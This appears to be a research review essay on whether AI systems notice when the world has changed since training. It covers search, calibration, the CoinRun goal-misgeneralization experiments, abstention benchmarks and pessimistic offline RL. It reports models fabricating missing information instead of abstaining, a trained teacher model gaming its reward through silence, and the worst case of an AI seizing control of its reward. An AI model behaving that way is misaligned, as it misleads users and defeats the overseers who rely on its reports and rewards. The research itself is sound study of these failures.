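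| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

These scores understate how well search works in everyday use, because many of the questions came from a set that experts had rewritten until leading models failed. On the easiest group of questions, GPT-5.4 scored 85.7% with search. Even the people who wrote the questions had trouble keeping them current, and most of the errors Hu and colleagues found in the official answers arose because the facts had changed.

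The best models failed mainly because, after finding everything they needed, they were misled by other pages. Hu and colleagues studied this by giving GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of pages. It answered 70.8% of questions correctly from the right pages alone, and 64.6% when outdated pages were added. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when the researchers mixed in pages that answered a slightly different question, many of them newer than the right page. It fell to 43.1% when they added old claims under new dates and invented facts as well, and to 34.0% when they also hid the pages' web addresses. The models judged pages largely by their dates and sources. Asking GPT-5.4-mini to assess each page before answering raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%, but the same method made GLM-4.7-Flash do worse.

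In these tests, one page contradicted another. There is less evidence on how often a model trusts its memory over a page it has found. Gemini 3 Pro trusted its memory in its reasoning but rarely in its answers. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study, Claude 3.5 Haiku searched and then declined to answer 79 times, and in 31 of those cases it mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. The researchers suspect that their own software had failed to pass on the search results, so these cases may not show the same fault.

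### Training on newer text and editing stored facts

Further training changes more of the model than an instruction does. OLMo2's developers trained it on a large web collection and then on a smaller, selected one, and the second stage moved the year implied by its grammar forward by two years. Training on example conversations had less effect on the grammar. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in those conversations, the model's stated year followed almost exactly, but the year implied by its grammar matched the target in only one of eight cases and came within a year of it in another. New training can also damage a model's existing knowledge, which is one reason developers don't update their models every week.

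Editing changes the particular numbers inside a model that store a fact, without retraining the rest. Edits to the year a model stated hit all eight targets, from 1988 to 2223, and edits to the year its grammar implied came within six years of every target. Neither kind of edit carried over to the other. After the researchers edited one model to say that the year was 2041, its grammar still implied 2020. A new tax law or a new kind of job affects far more of a model's answers than the current year does, so somebody would have to find and edit every conclusion that depended on it.

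### Old facts and old habits

A model with an outdated lead limit could look up the current one and immediately give good advice. A habit of judgment is harder to replace. A hiring model that had learned to trust tailored applications could search, find that language models now write them, say so when asked, and still rank them first. The gap between the year a model states and the year its grammar implies is a small example of the same mismatch between what a model reports and how it behaves. It is unknown whether this mismatch extends to important decisions.

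Researchers could find out by using decisions whose right answer changed after a model's cutoff, such as which of two applicants is likelier to finish a job. The model would face each decision under four conditions:

1. It has no help.
2. It can search.
3. It receives the changed fact in its instructions.
4. It receives an equivalent fact about an invented platform, where applicants send, say, a coloured token instead of a letter, so that it has no old habit to overcome.

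Suppose the model makes 40 mistakes in 100 decisions without help, 25 with search, 20 when given the fact, and 5 on the invented platform. Search therefore corrects 15 mistakes. Another 5 come from failing to search or misreading the results. About 15 come from the old habit, since the model had the fact and made few mistakes on the invented platform, where it had no habit to follow. The last 5 are ordinary errors. This calculation assumes that the invented cases are as hard as the real ones, which the researchers could check with a model trained on newer data.

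A test of whether a model accounts for changes since its training would need to score what the model decides as well as what it says. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of false facts that researchers had planted in models, offers a useful method: graders look for details and assumptions in an answer that would make sense only if the false fact were true. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) has 689 counterfactual questions that test whether a model told to ignore everything after a certain date reasons as if it were that date. Researchers could adapt these to test whether a model can reason as if it were a later date. The test should also include decisions for which nothing has changed. Otherwise a model could score well by treating everything it had learned as outdated, and it would then give bad advice about things that have not changed.

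## Whether an AI can tell when its judgment no longer applies

An AI can slow down or ask for help in a new situation only if it has some sign that the situation is new. That sign is usually a drop in its confidence, so if it stays confident after the world has changed, it carries on as before.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and is 99% confident in each. If it is well calibrated, about 10 are wrong. But if the world has changed and its accuracy has fallen to 80% while its confidence has stayed at 99%, about 200 are wrong. A rule that sends every decision below 95% confidence to a person would catch none of these errors. The person would receive no requests and might conclude that the AI was working well.

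### Signs of an unfamiliar situation

The simplest warning sign is a low top probability. A model gives each possible answer y a score L(y), called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(L(y)) / Σ_z exp(L(z))

If three answers score 4, 0 and 0, the best one gets a probability of 96.5%. It gets the same probability if they score −6, −10 and −10, because only the differences between scores count. The top probability can therefore be high even when all the available answers are bad.

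Developers can also train several models on the same data and treat disagreement among them as a warning. But models with the same gap in their data may all fill it in the same way. Five forecasters trained on the old Arctic records would all predict a 5% chance of a storm. Using models from different companies only partly solves this, because they often make the same mistakes too.

Another method measures how far a new case is from the training examples. Deep SVDD, a well-known version, trains a neural network to map those examples into as small a sphere as possible, then measures how far a new case lands from the centre. The result depends on which features the network picks up, so the method can miss a small but important difference. It also can't detect a change in what a familiar input means.

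A language model can state how confident it is, but it generates that statement as it does any other text, so the statement may not match the implicit probabilities behind its answers. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal et al., 2026) reports such a mismatch. It also reports that irrelevant facts, such as the results of earlier independent events, influenced the implicit probabilities, and that ordinary multiple-choice tests don't reveal this influence.

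### The agent that ignored the coin

The CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of collecting the coin, is a good test of these methods because a person would notice at once that the coin had moved. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent ask a mentor for help at any step. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking, since an agent can usually do better by asking more.

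Even occasional help improved the results. But the agent did worse when it asked for help because its action probabilities showed uncertainty than when it asked at random. Using uncertainty, it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level. Deep SVDD did roughly as well as random asking when it used the agent's internal representation of the screen. It did less well with the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels.

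To test whether a controller could better choose when to ask for help, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the new levels, which developers could rarely do for a real system. Both did far better than every other method. The controller that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other saw only the agent's internal representation, and asked on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% of steps without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

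Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin. In training, running right was enough to earn the reward, so the agent did not need to learn what a coin was. An alarm that relies on the agent's internal state would then be unable to detect that the coin had moved.

Czempin and colleagues continued this work in 2026 with a different rule: once the agent asks for help, the mentor keeps control until the level ends. Plaut, one of the team, describes this rule in his research agenda. The baseline was an agent that hands over randomly chosen levels from the start. Deep SVDD and disagreement among several models did no better than this baseline. Asking for help when the top probability was low did better, possibly because the mentor can go back for the coin even if the agent asks only at the wall.

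Asking for help at random steps also did well. With a hypothetical 1% chance per step, the agent would have asked in 39% of levels after 50 steps and in 95% after 300, so it would get help mostly where it was taking too long. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. He and his colleagues suspect that the standard detectors failed because a small object in a new place is a subtler change than those researchers usually test them on.

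The problem extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask an expert for help, in 19 environments including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several.

Danesh and colleagues had to set each agent's threshold for asking for help without access to the new tasks. To choose it, they trained a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks and let it ask the full agent for help. This worked fairly well, and choosing thresholds in the real test conditions instead improved results little in most environments. A more flexible rule for when to ask, trained in the new conditions, improved results greatly in 10 of the 19 environments. The main weakness was therefore probably the simple score the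 agents relied on, rather than a badly chosen threshold.

More varied training can prevent the CoinRun failure altogether. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the failure became less common as more training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. This fix is easy and effective, but somebody first has to realise that the coin might move. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes a method that let an agent keep learning in the new levels without rewards. The method's developers say that the agent went back for coins where an ordinary agent stayed stuck at the wall.

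### Confidence that is wrong but useful

Language models learn from much more varied data than a game-playing agent does, so they are more likely to represent whatever has changed. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) examines whether a chat model's top probability shows when its answer is wrong. The 2025 version covers 15 models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. The models were generally overconfident, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. In the October 2024 version, which covers 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero.

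Poorly calibrated confidence can still help distinguish right decisions from wrong ones. If the AI is 99% confident in the 800 right decisions out of the 1,000 and 97% confident in the 200 wrong ones, flagging decisions below 95% confidence still catches no errors, but flagging those below 98% catches all of them.

To measure this, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, scored 52%, and GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate, scored 86%. Across the 14 models, this score had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. Chat training seems to distort a model's information about its uncertainty without erasing it, and that information gets better as models improve. This supports the view that capable AI will cope with unprecedented situations.

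The remaining difficulty is choosing the threshold. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. A model with a probability p of being right should answer if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 67% when c is 2. These values don't suit a miscalibrated model, so Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh chose each threshold using 20 questions with known answers. That was enough to improve scores substantially, but in an unprecedented situation there may not be 20 known answers. The questions also came from established tests, so the results don't show whether the top probability would fall when the right answer had changed since training.

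### Why models answer anyway

A good warning is useless if the AI ignores it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer or that the models lacked the information to answer. One question was how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight provided. Others had answers that changed after the models' training data ended. On these outdated questions, models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to decline to answer less often. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

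Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. The reasoning models often made up information that was missing from the question. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, yet fail to abstain when it can't. Unlike the CoinRun agent, these models had information about whether they should answer but didn't act on it.

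The 24% figure comes from modified versions of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Giving OpenAI's o1 more reasoning effort had mixed effects on abstention. These models are much weaker than the best ones of 2026, so the results show that reasoning training can make abstention worse, but not whether it still does in newer models. A carefully written instruction about when not to answer improved abstention, much as explicit instructions on when to quit made AI agents safer. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such instructions fix the underlying weakness.

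*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' made-up answers to the way developers train and test them. Many tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. The paper proposes changing the scoring of the tests that developers already compete on, because adding new tests for made-up answers would leave the old incentive in place. If tests deducted 9 points for a wrong answer, for example, guessing would be worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

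This explanation is convincing, and the change would be fairly easy to make. But test designers can reward a model for admitting ignorance only if they know the right answer, or know that there isn't one. Models would learn to decline questions that people already know are difficult, and it is uncertain how far this habit would carry over to situations nobody had foreseen.

Good average calibration can also hide errors in particular cases. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) tests whether a model's confidence is logically consistent. For example, "tax revenue will fall" can't be less likely than "tax revenue will fall and unemployment will rise." In 31% of cases, models gave lower confidence to the claim that had to be at least as likely, and common methods for improving calibration did not correct this. A finance ministry therefore could not safely treat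 a model's 90% confidence in a forecast as a probability, even if nine in ten of the model's past 90% forecasts had come true.

### Why no alarm detects every change

Suppose an alarm uses what an AI can observe in each situation to warn that the AI's judgment may no longer apply. To be useful, the alarm must stay silent in some situations. If the right response changes only in those situations, the alarm will miss the change. No alarm of this kind can therefore detect every possible change unless it always goes off.

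Looking at many cases together helps detect common changes but not rare ones. If a change affects one case in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that none of the next 1,000 cases will show it, yet a single affected case could cause a disaster.

An alarm also has to ignore most of what is new. CoinRun generates a fresh layout for every level, so an alarm that reacted to any difference would go off every time. People know that the coin matters more than the background because they understand the game. Better statistics alone can't supply that understanding, and in a world that AI has changed, people may not yet know which differences matter either.

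*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers limit the problem by defining the conditions in which a system is supposed to be safe, then monitoring whether it has left them. A self-driving car built for Europe should not be expected to read Chinese traffic signs. It may also fail on a European sign that appeared in few training images, or that it failed to learn for some other reason. Engineers can look for such gaps because they have a list of European signs, but nobody has a list of all the situations that could arise for an AI that advises on any subject in any country.

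Some possibilities will therefore be missing from the AI's picture of the world. If none of the explanations it considers includes the change, they can all lead to the same wrong answer. The AI will then assign that answer a high probability, find no disagreement among its models, and sincerely report that it is confident.

### Watching the results

An AI can notice that its predictions are failing even if it never imagined the change responsible. For example, the weather adviser might still expect a storm on 5% of mornings with a scattered cloud when the true figure is now 40%. It would then see about four storms in ten such mornings. If the old figure were still right, the chance of four or more would be only about 1 in 1,000. The adviser can therefore conclude that something is wrong without knowing anything about the lower atmosphere.

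Checking outcomes would also expose the overconfident AI with the 1,000 decisions. Suppose a person checks 20 of its decisions at random and raises the alarm if at least two are wrong. If the AI is 99% accurate, the chance of a false alarm is less than 2%. If its accuracy has fallen to 80%, the check will reveal the problem 93% of the time.

Another safeguard is to check an action's likely consequences before taking it. Hodge and colleagues include unsafe outputs, such as dangerous plans, among the things monitors should detect. The AI that reviews chemistry experiments could require that every new compound first be made in an amount too small to hurt anyone if it exploded. This would protect people from an explosion even if the AI completely misjudged the compound, but not from a danger nobody had considered, such as a poisonous gas.

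Results sometimes come too late, as with the five-year loans, or only after irreparable harm. Plaut suggests that AI systems could learn from close calls, such as two cars that miss each other by inches, but he doesn't yet have a method for this. His proofs assume that similar situations carry similar risks, whereas a close call may differ only slightly from a fatal crash. Watching results also fails when people's reactions make a harmful prediction come true, as with the property website whose estimates were accurate but had doubled prices.

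Another precaution is to keep a reserve of doubt. Suppose the AI that is 99% confident allows a 5% chance that its experience no longer applies, in which case it would be right only half the time. Its overall confidence becomes

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 96.6%

Without the reserve, the scoring rule above would have the AI act at 99% confidence as long as an error would do less than 99 times as much harm as success would do good. With the reserve, it stops acting once the harm would be more than about 28 times the good. This makes it more careful when the stakes are high, without having to detect anything. But if its true accuracy is 80%, it should stop once the harm would be more than 4 times the good, so a 5% reserve is far too small. A much larger reserve would make it hesitate over many decisions that it still gets right.

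### What would settle the question for agents on long tasks

An agent that works alone for hours may take thousands of steps. If its alarm goes off needlessly on 1% of them, it will interrupt its user ten times in a task of 1,000 steps. To keep this to one needless interruption in ten tasks, the rate has to fall to 1 in 10,000 steps, and an alarm that goes off so rarely will probably miss more real changes. The agent also has to ask in time. Asking at the wall was early enough in CoinRun, but an agent that manages a company's records has to ask before it deletes the only copy.

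Plaut knows of no systematic study of whether language models learn wrong goals in the way the CoinRun agent did. One obstacle is that developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell which situations are new to a model. Researchers could avoid this problem by changing something themselves in the middle of a task. For example, they could run 200 trials in which an agent moves customer records to a new system. In 100 of them, the old system would stop keeping backups halfway through, and a line in a log would be the only sign. In the other 100, only the screen layout would change.

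The researchers would count how often the agent asked for help after the change and before its first irreversible step. Suppose it did so in 80 of the trials with lost backups and 10 of the trials with a new layout. An agent that asked for help in 90 trials at random would do so in about 45 of each kind, so this result would be strong evidence that the agent could recognise a change that mattered. A result of 50 and 40 would be little better than chance.

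If the agent failed, the researchers could test whether its internal state contained any sign that the backups were gone. If it did, developers might be able to train the agent to act on that information. If it didn't, as seems to have happened with the coin, the agent would need broader training or a separate monitor for the backups.

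## Whether pessimism makes learned agents safer

An AI that can't tell when its judgment no longer applies might still avoid the worst mistakes if it gives a lower rating to every action it knows little about. Nobody can run Cohen and Hutter's ideal pessimistic agent, but researchers have trained thousands of simpler ones, mostly in offline reinforcement learning.

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from a fixed record of past actions and results, without trying any actions itself during training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, which is expensive in robotics and dangerous in medicine or driving. An agent could instead learn from a hospital's years of records of treatments and their results, without experimenting on patients. Any AI that works after its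 knowledge cutoff is in a similar position, because it has to decide what to do now from a record of the past.

### Why the best-looking action is often a fluke

The obvious method, choosing the action with the best average result in the record, can fail when some actions have rarely been tried. Suppose one action always earns 0.5, while each of 20 others earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.25. The record contains hundreds of trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others. The chance that at least one of the 20 earned 1 in its only trial is 99.7% (1 − 0.75^20). When that happens, the agent will choose such an action and earn, on average, half of what it could have.

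Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. They prove that a very long record can still mislead such an agent, even if the best action makes up more than 90% of it. Each average is unbiased, but the agent uses the same data to estimate the actions and to choose among them, so it tends to choose an action whose average is too high by chance.

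The problem gets worse when an agent has to plan several steps ahead. Many agents learn a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, using the rule

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum picks the next action that the agent overestimates most, and the rule passes that error back to the step before. If each step adds an overestimate of 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the total error can reach 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. An agent that could experiment would correct the error by trying the overrated action and getting less reward than it expected, but an offline agent can't, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

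### A margin for ignorance

A pessimist subtracts a margin from each average, and makes the margin larger when there are fewer trials. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the record contains n trials of an action, its score is

mean − sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

This is a lower confidence bound. The action's true value is below it with probability at most δ, provided the trials were independent and took place in the same world where the agent will act.

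With δ = 0.05, an action with 1,000 trials and a mean of 0.60 scores 0.557. An action with 4 trials and a mean of 0.80 scores 0.121, so the pessimist takes the first. Rashidinejad and colleagues use almost the same formula, but multiply the 2 inside the logarithm by the number of actions, so that all the bounds are likely to hold at once. With two actions, this lowers the scores to 0.553 and 0.060 but doesn't change the choice.

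If the world changes and the first action is now worth 0.20, its score is still 0.557, because the formula includes a margin for having little data but doesn't account for the data's age. More trials from before the change would make the error worse, since a million trials would raise the score to 0.599. An employer's hiring agent with ten years of records would therefore be especially confident that a tailored application indicates effort.

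### Pessimism in practice

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a model of the environment on the record and let the agent practise inside it. The danger is that the agent will find places where the model is wrong and seems to offer large rewards. They therefore replace each reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates how wrong the model may be about that action in that situation, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 2 (the figures are invented), an action with a reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.3 is worth 0.4, less than a familiar action with a reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.02. A similar method, MOReL, uses a cut-off instead, and ends the practice run when the agent reaches a situation where the uncertainty is too high. A penalty allows the agent to take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. This can be useful when the people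 or machines in the record performed badly, or were doing a different task.

Yu and colleagues prove that the agent will get at least as much reward in the real world as in the penalised model, as long as u is never smaller than the model's true error. Nobody can check that condition without knowing the real world, so in practice they estimate u from the model's own predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual estimate, which is how much several models disagree. This disagreement reflects a lack of knowledge rather than chance. But like the forecasters trained on the old Arctic records, these models may all make the same outdated prediction, and u will then be small.

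Conservative Q-learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, needs no model of the environment. The agent learns its values by minimising

α × (average Q of the actions it would choose − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared error on the record)

The first part lowers the value of actions that the agent likes more than the record justifies. For a single decision, the solution is

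Q(a) = average reward − α × (π(a)/b(a) − 1)

where π(a) is how often the agent would choose the action and b(a) is how often it appears in the record. Suppose α is 0.01 and the agent would choose each of two actions half the time, but one makes up 99% of the record and the other 1%. The rare action loses 0.01 × (50 − 1) = 0.49, while the common one gains about 0.005.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the agent won't overestimate its policy's value. The required α shrinks as the record grows. This is sensible when the only problem is a short record, but in a changed world, an agent that set α this way would use very little caution if it had a large, outdated record.

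Other methods keep the agent close to the policy that produced the record, usually by penalizing it for choosing differently. According to Rashidinejad and colleagues, these methods had worked better on records of near-experts, while methods like MOPO had worked better on records of random behaviour. If the world has changed, an agent that stays close to the experts of ten years ago repeats decisions that may no longer be right.

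In 2020, conservative Q-learning often scored two to five times as high as earlier methods. Researchers have since become more concerned about too much pessimism. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) learn from several recorded steps at a time instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to what the recorded policy achieved. They report that this reduces excessive pessimism and consistently beats one-step methods on D4RL, a standard set of simulated tasks from 2020. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes the use of penalties like MOPO's on real robots. But D4RL tests agents in the same simulated worlds that produced the records, so a high score is no evidence that an agent would cope with a changed world.

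### What the proofs require

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study an agent that plans backwards from the last step and subtracts a margin Γ from every value it estimates. If no estimate is wrong by more than its margin, then over H steps

loss ≤ 2 × the sum over steps h = 1 to H of E*[Γ_h(s, a)]

The loss is how much less the agent earns than the best possible policy. E* is the average over the situations the best policy would encounter and the actions it would take. The record therefore has to cover only what the best policy would do, so gaps in the data about bad actions do no harm. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for a class of problems with a simple linear structure, no other method could do much better in the worst case with the same record.

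Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a number C*. For each situation and action, they divide how often the best policy would be there by how often the record is, and C* is the largest of these ratios. It is 1 if a perfect expert produced the record. For a single repeated choice with N trials, the pessimist's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to

sqrt(C*/N)

With 10,000 trials, this is 0.014 if the best action makes up half the record (C* = 2), and 0.1 if it makes up 1% (C* = 100). If the best action never appears, C* is infinite and there is no guarantee. When the best action makes up more than half the record, copying the most common action improves much faster than pessimism as the record grows.

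Both proofs assume that the record comes from the world in which the agent will act. Jin and colleagues call this assumption "compliance" and consider it minimal. It is fair for a factory robot, but it fails if AI changes the economy after the record is made.

The bound of Jin and colleagues holds for every starting situation, so it still applies if the agent meets different situations in which actions have the same results as before. The margins will be large where the record contains little data, so the agent will be suitably careful there. If familiar actions start to have different results, the bound fails unless someone can limit the size of the change. If the reward at each of H steps has changed by at most Δ, the agent's policy may have lost up to HΔ in value and a rival policy may have gained up to HΔ, so the bound grows by 2HΔ. Over ten steps with Δ = 0.05, this adds 1 to the possible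 loss on a total of at most 10, which may be tolerable. For the single action whose value fell from 0.60 to 0.20, Δ is 0.40, which adds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and makes the guarantee almost useless.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also protect an agent whose goal is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five methods to control simulated walking robots and robot arms. In many cases they replaced the true rewards in the record with their negatives, zeros or random numbers.

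One robot, a hopper, was supposed to move forward quickly without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the record, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

This happened because recording stopped whenever the hopper fell, so the record contained almost nothing about what happens afterwards. Suppose every reward is 0, a full run lasts 1,000 steps, and a pessimistic agent expects to lose 1 for each step outside the record (invented figures). It would then expect to lose 950 if it fell at step 50 and nothing if it stayed upright. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent acts as if it had to stay within the record for the whole run, which they call a "survival instinct". This leads to good behaviour when most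 ways of staying within the record are good, which is common because people stop a recording when something goes wrong.

Copying the recorded actions isn't enough. In a small test world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, an agent that imitated the record failed, while pessimistic agents given wrong rewards reached the key. The imitator copied actions from the record without considering that some of them led to places where the record ended.

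The effect disappeared when staying within the record was no sign of success. For another robot, the half-cheetah, every recorded run lasted 1,000 steps however badly it went, and agents with wrong rewards usually did no better than the policy in the record. Agents with wrong rewards also did worse when the record contained more varied behaviour, because there were more ways to survive and only some were good. More varied data therefore made these agents depend more on having the right reward, whereas more varied training had helped the CoinRun agent learn the right goal. Some methods also benefited much less than others, and conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed almost completely on one of the walking robots.

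This is encouraging for a well-meaning AI that has misunderstood its instructions, because a record of careful people shows what they avoid. If a pessimistic coffee robot had learned from thousands of mornings in kitchens where nobody ever broke a vase, it would go around the vase even if its reward ignored vases. Li and colleagues also tried deleting every unsafe step from some records. In these preliminary tests, ordinary pessimistic methods did about as well as the best methods designed for safety, though one group of tasks remained difficult.

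However, the limits of the record reflect what was dangerous when people made it. Suppose a laboratory agent uses only procedures that chemists have carried out safely many times. A supplier then starts making one ingredient by a new, AI-designed method that leaves an explosive impurity. The agent stays within the record and causes an explosion. Li and colleagues caution that even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour if the data are biased against what people want. A change in the world can make a helpful bias harmful even if the record stays the same.

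### Keeping a language model close to its base model

Developers of language models use a related form of caution. They first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to earn rewards, which often come from a second model that predicts what people will like. To keep it from producing strange text that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty for departing from the base model π₀. The trained model π maximises

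(average reward) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the texts x that the trained model writes. The best solution, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, is in proportion to

π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

Training therefore can't produce text that the base model would never write, but it can make unlikely text common. Suppose the base model gives an ordinary answer 99.9% of the time and a strange one 0.1% of the time. If the strange answer earns 7 more points and β is 1, the trained model will give the strange one 52% of the time.

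Developers hope that this penalty will stop the model from doing what people wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can't rely on it in new situations, because the base model only predicts what people would do. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the base model gives it a probability of 1%. A trained model that also takes the action 1% of the time gets no penalty. In a new situation, a careful predictor has to give some probability to many actions that people would never take, and further training can steer the model toward whichever of these earns the most reward.

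Their proof uses an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. As in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof, each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event. After that, the twin predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. If describing the twin takes 10 extra bits, it has at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight. Switching to the twin's behaviour then adds at most ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 units of KL in total, however long the model continues.

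More training data hardly helps. A larger dataset includes more events, so the simplest event that has never happened is harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extraordinarily slowly. To illustrate, they compare the simplest new event in an adult's past month with the simplest one in a baby's second month of life. If AI made simple, unprecedented events more common, the penalty would become ineffective more often.

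Their worst case is an AI that seizes control of its own reward, which an AI with good motives wouldn't want to do. For honest mistakes, it matters more that the penalty is weakest where the base model is least able to predict what people would do.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model, playing both a teacher and a student. The teacher earned more reward when the student replied in a positive tone. They limited the total KL for each conversation to 10 or 20. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the KL limit, but after that the base model was also likely to stay silent, so further silence added little KL. With a limit of 10, the teacher was still silent much of the time.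 When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it rated the base model's teaching better than the trained teacher's in 85% of cases with the lower limit and 89% with the higher one.

In longer conversations with the same total limit, the average penalty per word was smaller, but silence was at least as common. A developer who watched only the average could therefore think the model was staying closer to its base. The experiment supports the claim that training can exploit simple behaviour that a base model fails to rule out. But it doesn't test an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is far weaker than the models of 2026.

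Cohen and colleagues would replace the base model with a pessimistic predictor of people. It keeps several plausible models of what a trusted person would do, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The AI asks for help with whatever probability is left over, which is zero if the models agree. For example, if one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%, the AI takes each action with a probability of 10% and asks for help with a probability of 80%.

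If the plausible models include the true model of the trusted person, an action that the person would never take gets a probability of zero. Cohen and colleagues summarise the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They don't yet know how to compute such a predictor for a real language model. A handful of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that the method could limit how far an AI surpasses people.

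The guarantee also covers only what the trusted person would never do. It would still hold after the world changed, but if that person still trusted tailored applications, the plausible models would agree on this, and the AI would trust the applications too, without asking.

Developers can apply the same idea to rewards by training several reward models and using the lowest score. Suppose three models score one answer 7, 7 and 6, and another 10, 9 and 2. The second has the higher average, but the first has the higher minimum, so the pessimistic rule selects it. This protects against answers that exploit a mistake in one or two of the models. But if all three learned from human ratings collected before a tax reform, they may each give 9 to advice based on the old law, so the lowest score would also be 9 and wouldn't reveal the mistake.

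### A margin for age

A pessimist could lower an action's score when its data are old, as well as when they are scarce. If an action's value can change by at most ρ a month and its trials are m months old on average, subtracting an extra ρm makes the lower bound valid again. Suppose ρ is 0.02 and the 1,000 trials of the first action are 24 months old on average. That action's score falls from 0.557 to 0.077, which is below its new value of 0.20. If the four trials of the other action are a month old, that action scores 0.101 and the pessimist switches to it.

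An agent that receives new data can also discard its oldest trials, which reduces the margin for age but increases the margin for scarcity. With 100 new trials a month and ρ = 0.01, the combined margin is smallest, at about 0.085, when the agent keeps slightly less than six months of trials. If the world changes ten times as fast, the agent should keep only about five weeks of trials, and the smallest possible margin rises to about 0.18. Faster change therefore makes even a well-designed pessimistic agent more cautious about everything, including tasks it used to do well.

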